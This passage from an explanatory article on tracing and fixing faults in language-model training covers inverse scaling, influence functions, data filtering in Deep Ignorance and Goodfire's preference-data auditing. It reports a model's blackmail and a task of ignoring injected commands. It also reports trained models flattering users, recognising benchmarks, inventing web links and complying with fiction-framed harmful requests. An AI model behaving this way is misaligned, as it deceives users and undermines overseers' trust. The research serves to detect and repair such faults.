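Many of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM, whose largest version had taken about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks. On six, they fell and then rose again, and on one they rose throughout. When the team put a single solved example in the prompt, those four declines also levelled off or reversed. Scores on TruthfulQA had shown a similar recovery.

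Wei and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A small model can do neither the real task nor the easier one that resembles it, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has learned the easier task and gives its answer, which is wrong. A large model can tell the two tasks apart. Despite the recovery, the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest on several of the tasks.

Trends can also reverse for the worse. In one contest task, a model had to ignore commands hidden in the text it was given. McKenzie and colleagues report that larger models did better up to a certain size and then worse. A developer who had tested only the smaller ones would have expected the weakness to disappear. The same problem may arise when a model uses more computation to answer a question. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which results get worse as this computation increases.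 Results from small models can therefore suggest what to test in a large one, but they are a poor substitute for testing it.

### Which examples taught the model

When a fault appears, a developer may want to know which training examples caused it. The most direct method is to leave some examples out and train the model again. Tice and colleagues did this by leaving out most of the text about AI. Testing each document individually this way would take billions of training runs.

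An influence function estimates the answer without retraining. For a training passage *z* and an output *q*, it gives the approximate change in the log-probability of *q* if *z* had counted slightly more in training:

$$I(z,q)=\nabla\log p(q)\cdot H^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z)$$

The term ∇log *p*(*z*) is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how training on *z* pushes that parameter. The term ∇log *p*(*q*) shows which pushes would make the output more probable. *H* describes how sharply the total training loss rises when the parameters move away from their final values. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* gives less weight to pushes on parameters that the rest of the data strongly constrains.

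For example, if *z* pushes a model's two parameters by 2 and 1, and the output depends on them by 3 and −1, the influence without *H* would be 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5, so *z* would seem to make the output more likely. But if the rest of the data holds the first parameter ten times as firmly as the second, the influence becomes 6/10 − 1 = −0.4, and *z* makes the output slightly less likely.

For a model with a billion parameters, *H* has a billion billion entries, far too many to compute. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic used an approximation that made the calculation possible for large language models. The most influential passages tended to share words with the output in smaller models, but were more often related to it by theme in larger ones, where a passage in one language could also influence output in another. The team also found a limit in how the models generalized. When they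 reversed the order of a passage's key phrases, the passage lost nearly all its influence.

This evidence could help settle whether science fiction contributed to Claude's blackmail, but it would still be an estimate. The formula describes the effect of a very small change in the weight of one passage, and removing thousands of related stories could have a different effect. It also needs an output to start from, so somebody must already have seen the model misbehave.

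OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in 2025, finds long stretches of an OLMo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. The search is fast, its results are easy to check, and it can reveal that a model is quoting. But a match does not show that the passage caused the answer, since the model might have written the same words without it. Like a simple search for contamination, the tool misses paraphrases, and it could not have traced the liking for owls that a model learned from sequences of numbers. It also requires open training data, which most commercial developers do not provide.

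### Removing a subject before training

If a developer knows in advance what a model should not learn, it can remove the relevant text from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. They were especially concerned about open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train away the safeguards added in post-training.

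The filter had two stages. The first was a simple program that flagged any training document containing at least two key terms from a list, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92 per cent of the training documents passed this stage with little computation. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, could then be run on the flagged ones to determine which to remove.

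The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For one model, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42 per cent of the main pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a later stage. For another, they used the classifier in the later stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

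Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard four-option test of this knowledge, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss of general ability.

Removing a subject from the training data is also harder to undo than training a model to suppress what it has learned. The team trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, in 10,000 steps, and the models still had less knowledge of it than models with other safeguards. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity when a dangerous subject comes up. Further training on harmless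 Wikipedia text quickly disabled it but had no such effect on the filtered models.

But a filtered model can still use information it is given. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a summary of a research paper that contained the answer. An agent with web search could find such a summary itself. Circuit breaking worked better in this case, so the team recommends using both methods. No combination they tried withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied such text in the prompt.

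O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and a word list that flags one document in twelve must remove a good deal of harmless biology. That loss may be acceptable for a narrow and dangerous subject. The method is much less suited to prejudice or flattery, which have no vocabulary of their own and occur in text that a developer would want to keep. Adding false information was no substitute for filtering. Training models on invented documents with incorrect biology improved little on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the test.

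### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Some faults come from a pattern across many examples, none of which looks wrong on its own. For example, one hospital's scanner may leave a faint mark on its images. If that hospital treats most of the serious cases, a program can learn to predict serious disease from the mark instead of from signs of the disease. G-AUDIT, a tool for auditing medical datasets, looks for such shortcuts before training. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the hospital, it measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis and how easily a program can detect it in the data. An attribute that scores highly on both is a likely shortcut. The tool can't test attributes that weren't recorded.

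In June 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published a method that does not need such a list. It applies to preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers, one marked as better. During post-training, the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answers and less likely to give the rejected ones. Developers may intend to teach helpfulness, but the preferred answers can also share other traits, such as more bold type or more flattery.

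Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe how the method works. Before the preference training starts, they run the model on every prompt and both answers. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a table. The team groups features that tend to be active together. For each pair of answers *i* and each group of features *m*, they calculate *u*<sub>i,m</sub>, which measures how much more active the group is in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. They then compare prompts of one kind, *k*, with all the others:

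$$\Delta_{k,m}=\text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ for prompts of kind } k \;-\; \text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ for other prompts}$$

If *k* stands for questions about physics and *m* for praise of the user, a large positive value predicts that training will make the model flatter people who ask about physics. A second version of the method starts from what the answers contain and is better at finding changes that affect the whole dataset.

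The team tried both on Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 pairs that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models. They predicted how each group of features would change, then trained the model and measured the actual changes. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in changes across the whole dataset, but only 58 per cent for changes tied to one kind of prompt. A typical kind of prompt made up about 0.1 per cent of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

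One prediction from the dataset-wide analysis was that training on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, and the trained model did comply with more harmful requests. The team traced part of the change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a dangerous request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. According to Ai2 (2026), the team could trace this because it had access to the individual answers and to versions of the model from each stage of training.

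Other side effects appeared only on certain kinds of prompts. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that the trained model praised people who sent it pseudo-profound physics questions, although general tests had found almost no increase in flattery. The model had also learned to recognise which benchmark a question came from. It wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, which it had learned to do from training pairs in which the rejected answer was a polite refusal.

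### Repairing the faults

Once the team had found an unwanted concept, they could remove the examples that taught it or subtract a penalty from the reward. If *r* is the original reward and *s* measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, the new reward is *r* − *λs*, where *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Adding *λs* instead strengthens a behaviour. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, adjusting the reward was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests while keeping most of the gain in general ability.

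The team also tested such repairs on a fault they had planted. They rewrote 5 per cent of the training examples so that the answers mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to one set of test questions. The repairs greatly reduced that share.

The team were less successful at fixing the faults they had found with particular kinds of prompt. The best repair reduced all four faults it was tried on, but the reduction was statistically reliable for only one, a tendency to invent web links. The fan fiction persisted even after the team filtered the relevant examples out of the preference data. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of post-training. Tracing a fault to one dataset can therefore miss part of its cause in another.

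Penalizing one concept can also change others. When the team tried to reduce bold type, for example, the model often used fewer tables and emojis as well. That might be welcome, but a penalty on flattery could similarly reduce politeness or justified agreement. Bhalla and colleagues identify the formula's main weakness as its treatment of concepts as independent.

These results come from Goodfire, which developed the method and is building it into its own product. Ai2's account describes Goodfire's work but does not repeat the experiments. Other researchers could repeat them because Dolci is public.

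### Looking for faults nobody has named

All these methods work best when a developer knows what to look for. Forecasting a rare behaviour requires a definition of it, using an influence function requires an example of it, and filtering requires a description of the text to remove. Goodfire's method reduces this need by starting from the dataset and listing what training is likely to change, which can include effects nobody would have written a test for, such as the fish story.

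Someone still has to go through the list and recognise a problem. The researchers had a language model label the groups, then read examples themselves. One prediction was that the trained model would give more links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects. The links were almost always invented, but the researchers discovered this only by checking them. Someone reading quickly could easily have approved the change, because giving more links sounds like an improvement.

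The method also reveals only patterns that the autoencoder has separated into features. It is unclear whether the method would find a preference hidden in sequences of numbers. Its weaker predictions for particular kinds of prompt are a further limitation, because most of the unexpected faults involved such prompts.

The evidence so far covers mainly preference data, which is tiny compared with a pretraining collection. Goodfire plans to extend the method to other stages of training. Computation may not be the main obstacle, at least for simpler checks. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, and at the same rate a collection of 15 trillion tokens would take about six weeks. A search for unknown faults would take longer, and people would have to judge a far longer list of results. For pretraining text, developers still mostly search for faults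 that someone has already thought of.
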